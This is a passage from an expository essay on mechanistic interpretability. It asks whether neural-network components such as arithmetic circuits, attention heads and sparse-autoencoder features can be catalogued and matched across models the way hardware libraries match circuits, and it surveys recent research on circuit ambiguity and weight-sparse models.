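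*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) also studies GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but describes their arithmetic very differently. It argues that the models use a large collection of simple rules, each carried out by a few neurons. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers, and the correct answer gets the highest logit because many of these neurons raise it.

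Their method for labelling neurons closely resembles library matching. They examined neurons by hand and wrote a list of rule types. A program then found the sums on which each neuron contributed most to the correct answer and compared them with the sums that each rule should cover. A neuron got a rule's label if the overlap was greater than 0.6, and it could have several labels. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations in Llama 3 8B.

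That figure is high compared with coverage on chips, but it includes only neurons the researchers had already selected as important, and the rule list came from inspecting such neurons. A neuron can also meet the 0.6 threshold and still differ substantially from its label. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation, so a library would need largely separate entries for adding and subtracting.

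The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark model a neuron's input as a mixture of waves. A neuron whose main wave repeats every 10 numbers is active for answers with certain last digits, and one whose main wave repeats every 100 is active for a range of answers. Nikankin and colleagues could label the first neuron a rule about remainders and the second a rule about ranges. The accounts differ on whether these neurons are parts of one adder or implement separate rules that happen to support the same answer.

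Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combine to give 95.

How a model splits text into tokens also affects which adder it can learn. The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied treat a number such as 59 as one token, but some models read each digit separately and need a way to combine the digits. Small transformers trained on multi-digit addition can look more like hardware. Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, cited in *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), found that these transformers process the digits in parallel streams. But the streams use different algorithms for different digit positions, while the slices of a chip's adder are identical.

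*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still considers a unified account of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

### Which adders count as the same component

The answer depends on how much detail the library entry includes. For networks trained on modular addition, there are at least four options:

| What the entry specifies | Which networks match |
|---|---|
| The function, (*a* + *b*) mod *p* | Every network that is right on all pairs |
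| The use of several frequencies to narrow down the answer | Clock and Pizza networks, and probably some others |
| The Clock or the Pizza | Only networks that use that method |
| The method and its exact frequencies | Few networks, even with the same training data |

The first entry is the closest to functional matching in hardware. A program can test all 3,481 pairs modulo 59 almost instantly, and a perfect score proves that the network adds correctly on every input. By this standard, a Clock and a Pizza are the same component, just as the nine-NAND adder and its seven-gate equivalent are. But the test treats the whole network as one component, so it gives no information about the parts inside.

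The second entry identifies parts, because an analyst can sort the neurons by frequency and renumber each group. It seems the best choice for a library of modular adders because it tolerates differences between random seeds but still shows which neurons work together. It would miss networks that don't represent numbers with waves.

Predicting what happens when part of the network fails requires more detail. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from their Pizza network, and it got 33% of its answers right. Its accuracy depended on the distance between *a* and *b*, and was zero for some distances. When they did the same to the Clock network, its accuracy did not depend on that distance.

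Language models don't fit the first entry, because they make mistakes and do more than add. The helix is closer to the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark found it in all three models they tested and could measure how well it fitted each one. But so far it describes how the models store numbers better than how they add them.

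## What a library of network components would have to specify

A library entry for a full adder needs only a truth table for each output and a list of the differences a match may ignore, such as input order. The netlist already divides the circuit into gates and allows only 0 or 1 on each wire, so the entry doesn't have to define the parts or their possible values. An entry for a neural network component would have to define these too, starting with what the component is made of.

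### Heads, neurons, features or weights

Researchers often build network circuits from attention heads, and that choice affects which components seem to recur. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. Some of the heads shared by GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the names and colours tasks may therefore be needed for almost any task. Merullo and colleagues' experiment suggests that at least the inhibition heads do the same job in both circuits.

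Neurons are smaller units, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being inside a quotation, which the network represents as a pattern of values across many neurons.

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features. It can use the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. To read a feature, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's pattern, adds the results and applies ReLU:

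| Active features | Stored numbers | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is active and get worse when several are, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. Neither of the two numbers represents a single feature, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call a major obstacle to interpretation. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites theoretical results that a dense layer of width *d* can compute with up to about *d*² features, or about a million for a width of 1,000.

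A library could use features as its units instead of neurons, but a feature is more like the signal on a wire than like a gate. An analyst who knows that a wire carries the sum of two numbers still has to find the adder that computes it.

Another option is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weight matrices into simpler pieces in the hope that each has a recognisable function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) warn in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that these pieces may reflect the method that found them rather than the model's computation.

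### Changes that leave the output the same

A hardware library can use NPN equivalence to ignore reordering and inversion. Networks allow similar changes. Reordering the neurons in a layer makes no difference as long as each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight *w* and outgoing weight *v* can also be rescaled by any positive number *c*:

*v* · ReLU(*wx*) = (*v*/*c*) · ReLU(*cwx*)

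With *w* = 2, *v* = 3 and *x* = 5, the neuron contributes 3 × 10 = 30. Doubling *w* and halving *v* gives 1.5 × 20, which is also 30. Scaling the weights by a negative *c* would not work, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. But in Llama and Qwen models, each neuron multiplies two separately computed numbers, and only one of them passes through such a function. Reversing the signs of the other number and the outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged, much like adding two inverters to a wire.

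Attention heads also allow rotations. For the query (3, 4) and the key (1, 2), a position's score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. A quarter turn changes them to (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and the score is 8 + 3 = 11 again. If *W*_Q and *W*_K are the query and key matrices and *R* is any rotation matrix, then:

(*W*_Q *R*)(*W*_K *R*)ᵀ = *W*_Q *R* *R*ᵀ *W*_Kᵀ = *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ

The rotation disappears because *R* *R*ᵀ is the identity matrix. The same reasoning applies to the value and output matrices.

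A program can try all 96 transformations of a three-input function, but there are infinitely many rotations. It can instead use the product *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ as a canonical form, because the product is the same for every rotation. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) describes each head by two such products, one for where the head attends and one for what it copies.

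Allowing for these changes is enough to match networks only if they are otherwise identical. Separately trained networks usually differ in other ways, so matching them also requires a tolerance for those differences.

### How close a match has to be

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a precise definition of an approximate match. Let *f*_G(*z*) be the whole network's output on input *z*. Let *f*_C(*z*) be its output when only the circuit *C* runs normally and every other part is held at fixed values α. The circuit matches the network within a tolerance δ if:

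‖*f*_C(*z*) − *f*_G(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every *z* in a region *Z*

*Z* could contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel. To prove a match, Hadad and colleagues connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input. A verification program then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ, much as an equivalence checker compares two netlists. They applied this method to image networks and found that circuits chosen by testing sample inputs could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

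A library entry would have to state δ, *Z* and α, and the choice of α alone can change what a component seems to do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small Qwen model to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for new questions, so an analyst might have labelled the group a store of capitals.

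Replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals barely changed the answer. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12. The model depended on that constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons held information about any particular city.

The test must also specify which connections to keep. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept every outgoing connection from the circuit's selected parts instead of only the selected connections.

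### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed unit and a strict test, one network can contain many matches. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They searched it in two ways:

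- They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.
- They took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate results. Changing those neurons had to affect the output exactly as changing the intermediate results would.

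The first search found 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each. The second found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

One source of this ambiguity is that a neuron, unlike a wire in a netlist, can take more than two values. Suppose a neuron computes *a* + *b*, where both inputs are 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

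The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the second kind of search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match of the second kind. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

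Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, so these numbers don't mean that a network has thousands of unrelated mechanisms. However, the experiments on network size tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so a full search would have found more.

Choosing the smallest circuit helps only sometimes. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network that XORs the outputs of six parts, which compute *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and 0. The result is *x*₂. The first part alone gives this result, and so does any pair of an *x*₁ part and an *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ part, so there are five circuits from which nothing can be removed. Choosing the smallest would select the first part, but adding a second copy of that part would create a tie. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different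 explanation.

They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. If it does matter, researchers need stricter criteria, such as a requirement to justify everything a circuit leaves out. They accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales would have to show why.

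Later work suggests that it doesn't disappear. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the names task, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier results. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, even with the rest of the network's connections set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Twenty circuits found this way had 11 connections in common.

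But those 11 connections alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. When Chen and colleagues excluded three of them from the search, it could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, although it could still find one for each of the two sentence patterns separately. Circuits with low overlap can therefore still have important connections in common.

The test was also fairly loose, because a circuit only had to rank one name above another. With a different search method, the smallest overlap between any two circuits was 6% under a similar test. It rose to 34% when each circuit had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A stricter tolerance may therefore remove some of the alternatives.

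Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different-looking circuits can carry out the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using more common tokens for some circuits and rarer ones for others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small models on a task that required two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

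A library entry could describe a group of interchangeable circuits, much as functional matching treats two differently wired adders as the same component. An analyst could extract a circuit several times and keep the connections that recur, since a single extraction can't reveal the alternatives. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure averages over all the examples and returns one circuit, even if the model handles some examples differently.

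Sometimes the alternatives have no parts in common. Yavuz studied two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, which for the *Lion King* example had the answer Simba. This often made the model prefer the simpler question's answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three models, replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, there were two subsets with no neurons in common, and replacing either one was enough to change the answer.

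Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz noticed this only after looking at some of the results. The experiment shows which neurons can redirect an answer, but these may not be the neurons that normally produce it.

### Labelling heads from their weights

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, labels attention heads without running the model. It starts from the same table that researchers use to check whether induction heads copy, which shows how attending to each token changes every logit:

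*M* = *E* *W*_VO *U*

Here *W*_VO is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and *E* and *U* convert tokens to and from internal vectors. Earlier studies used such tables only for particular heads or operations, but Elhelo and Geva applied them to 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. The table's rows and columns are tokens, so rotating the model's internal vectors doesn't affect it.

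For each relation, they made a list of token pairs, such as countries and their capitals. A head's score was the share of pairs in which the second token was among the *k* tokens the head promoted most when it attended to the first. For most relations, *k* was 25 in the Llama models and 10 in the others. A head needed a score of only 15% to be labeled, so one that promoted the right capital for 15 of 100 countries could count as a country-to-capital head.

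Despite this low threshold, the labels identified heads that mattered. Elhelo and Geva removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation from Pythia 12B, up to 150 at a time, and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads:

| Relation | Accuracy before | Without the labelled heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
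| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

The scores also agreed well with what the heads did when the model ran. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations, but only 0.46 for matching companies with their products. MAPS found the name-copying heads that earlier studies had identified in GPT-2 Small and Medium, plus 25 more heads in Small and 46 more in Medium that do similar things. The highest scores for a given relation were similar across models, which is some evidence that these components recur.

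To label heads without a list of relations, Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the strongest entries in each head's table and asked it to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, whereas only about a tenth of heads have an established recurring label. In a human check, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed 80% of the time. However, a description of one head doesn't show that other models have a similar head.

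MAPS takes little compute because it needs no training and no example texts. Like the successor-head test, it doesn't show when a head attends to a given token. It can only represent operations that pair one token with another, and it describes fewer heads in the early layers. Many heads would also need more than one label. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the labelled heads had relations from more than one category, such as translation and grammar, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B.

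### One dictionary for several models

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by learning a dictionary of features. Its encoder turns a model's activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activations from that list. Each position in the list stands for one feature. Two autoencoders trained separately would number their features differently, so someone would still have to match the two dictionaries.

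*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this step by training one dictionary for several models. An encoder turns activations into a shared list *Z*, and each model *j* has its own decoder *D*ⱼ, which rebuilds its activations as *Z* *D*ⱼ. A feature might be the pattern (1, 0) in one model and (0.6, 0.8) in another, but it has the same position in *Z*, so the method allows for models that store the same information in rotated form. Crosscoders use a similar shared dictionary for several layers of a model, and researchers also train them on pairs of models.

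Here the matched units are features, and the main measure of success is how accurately the dictionary rebuilds each model's activations. This takes more computation than MAPS, because every model has to process the same inputs and the dictionary needs training. Adding a model to the library would require at least a new decoder.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a model uses the features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised version of the network, which would help show whether a shared feature comes from training.

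### Training with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained networks to be easier to read. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark:

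1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output from there to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied number determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The whole circuit has nine connections. Its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

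Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full sparse model and similarly capable dense models both made these mistakes. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is good evidence for the description. The circuit would be harder to find for someone who didn't know the task, because its six main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

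Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. Deleting weights after training takes less computing power, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that this did not simplify the circuits in two image models.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. The sparse model learned a quotation circuit similar to the earlier one. When the researchers changed its signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers think it plausible that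 sparse and dense models share circuit patterns, but describe their evidence as preliminary.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to label individual weights. They removed one weight at a time and found where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python function to identify such places, and the researchers tested the function on new text. The function passed if restoring the weight only where the function applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered no more than 25%.

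Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it in the places the function identifies lowers the error to 2.02, the recovery is 80%. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.09, a recovery of 10%, the description passes.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
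| Dense version of the short-story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The percentages come from samples of weights outside the attention heads. Each description shows when a weight matters, so an analyst could use it to find parts worth studying but would still have to work out what those parts compute.
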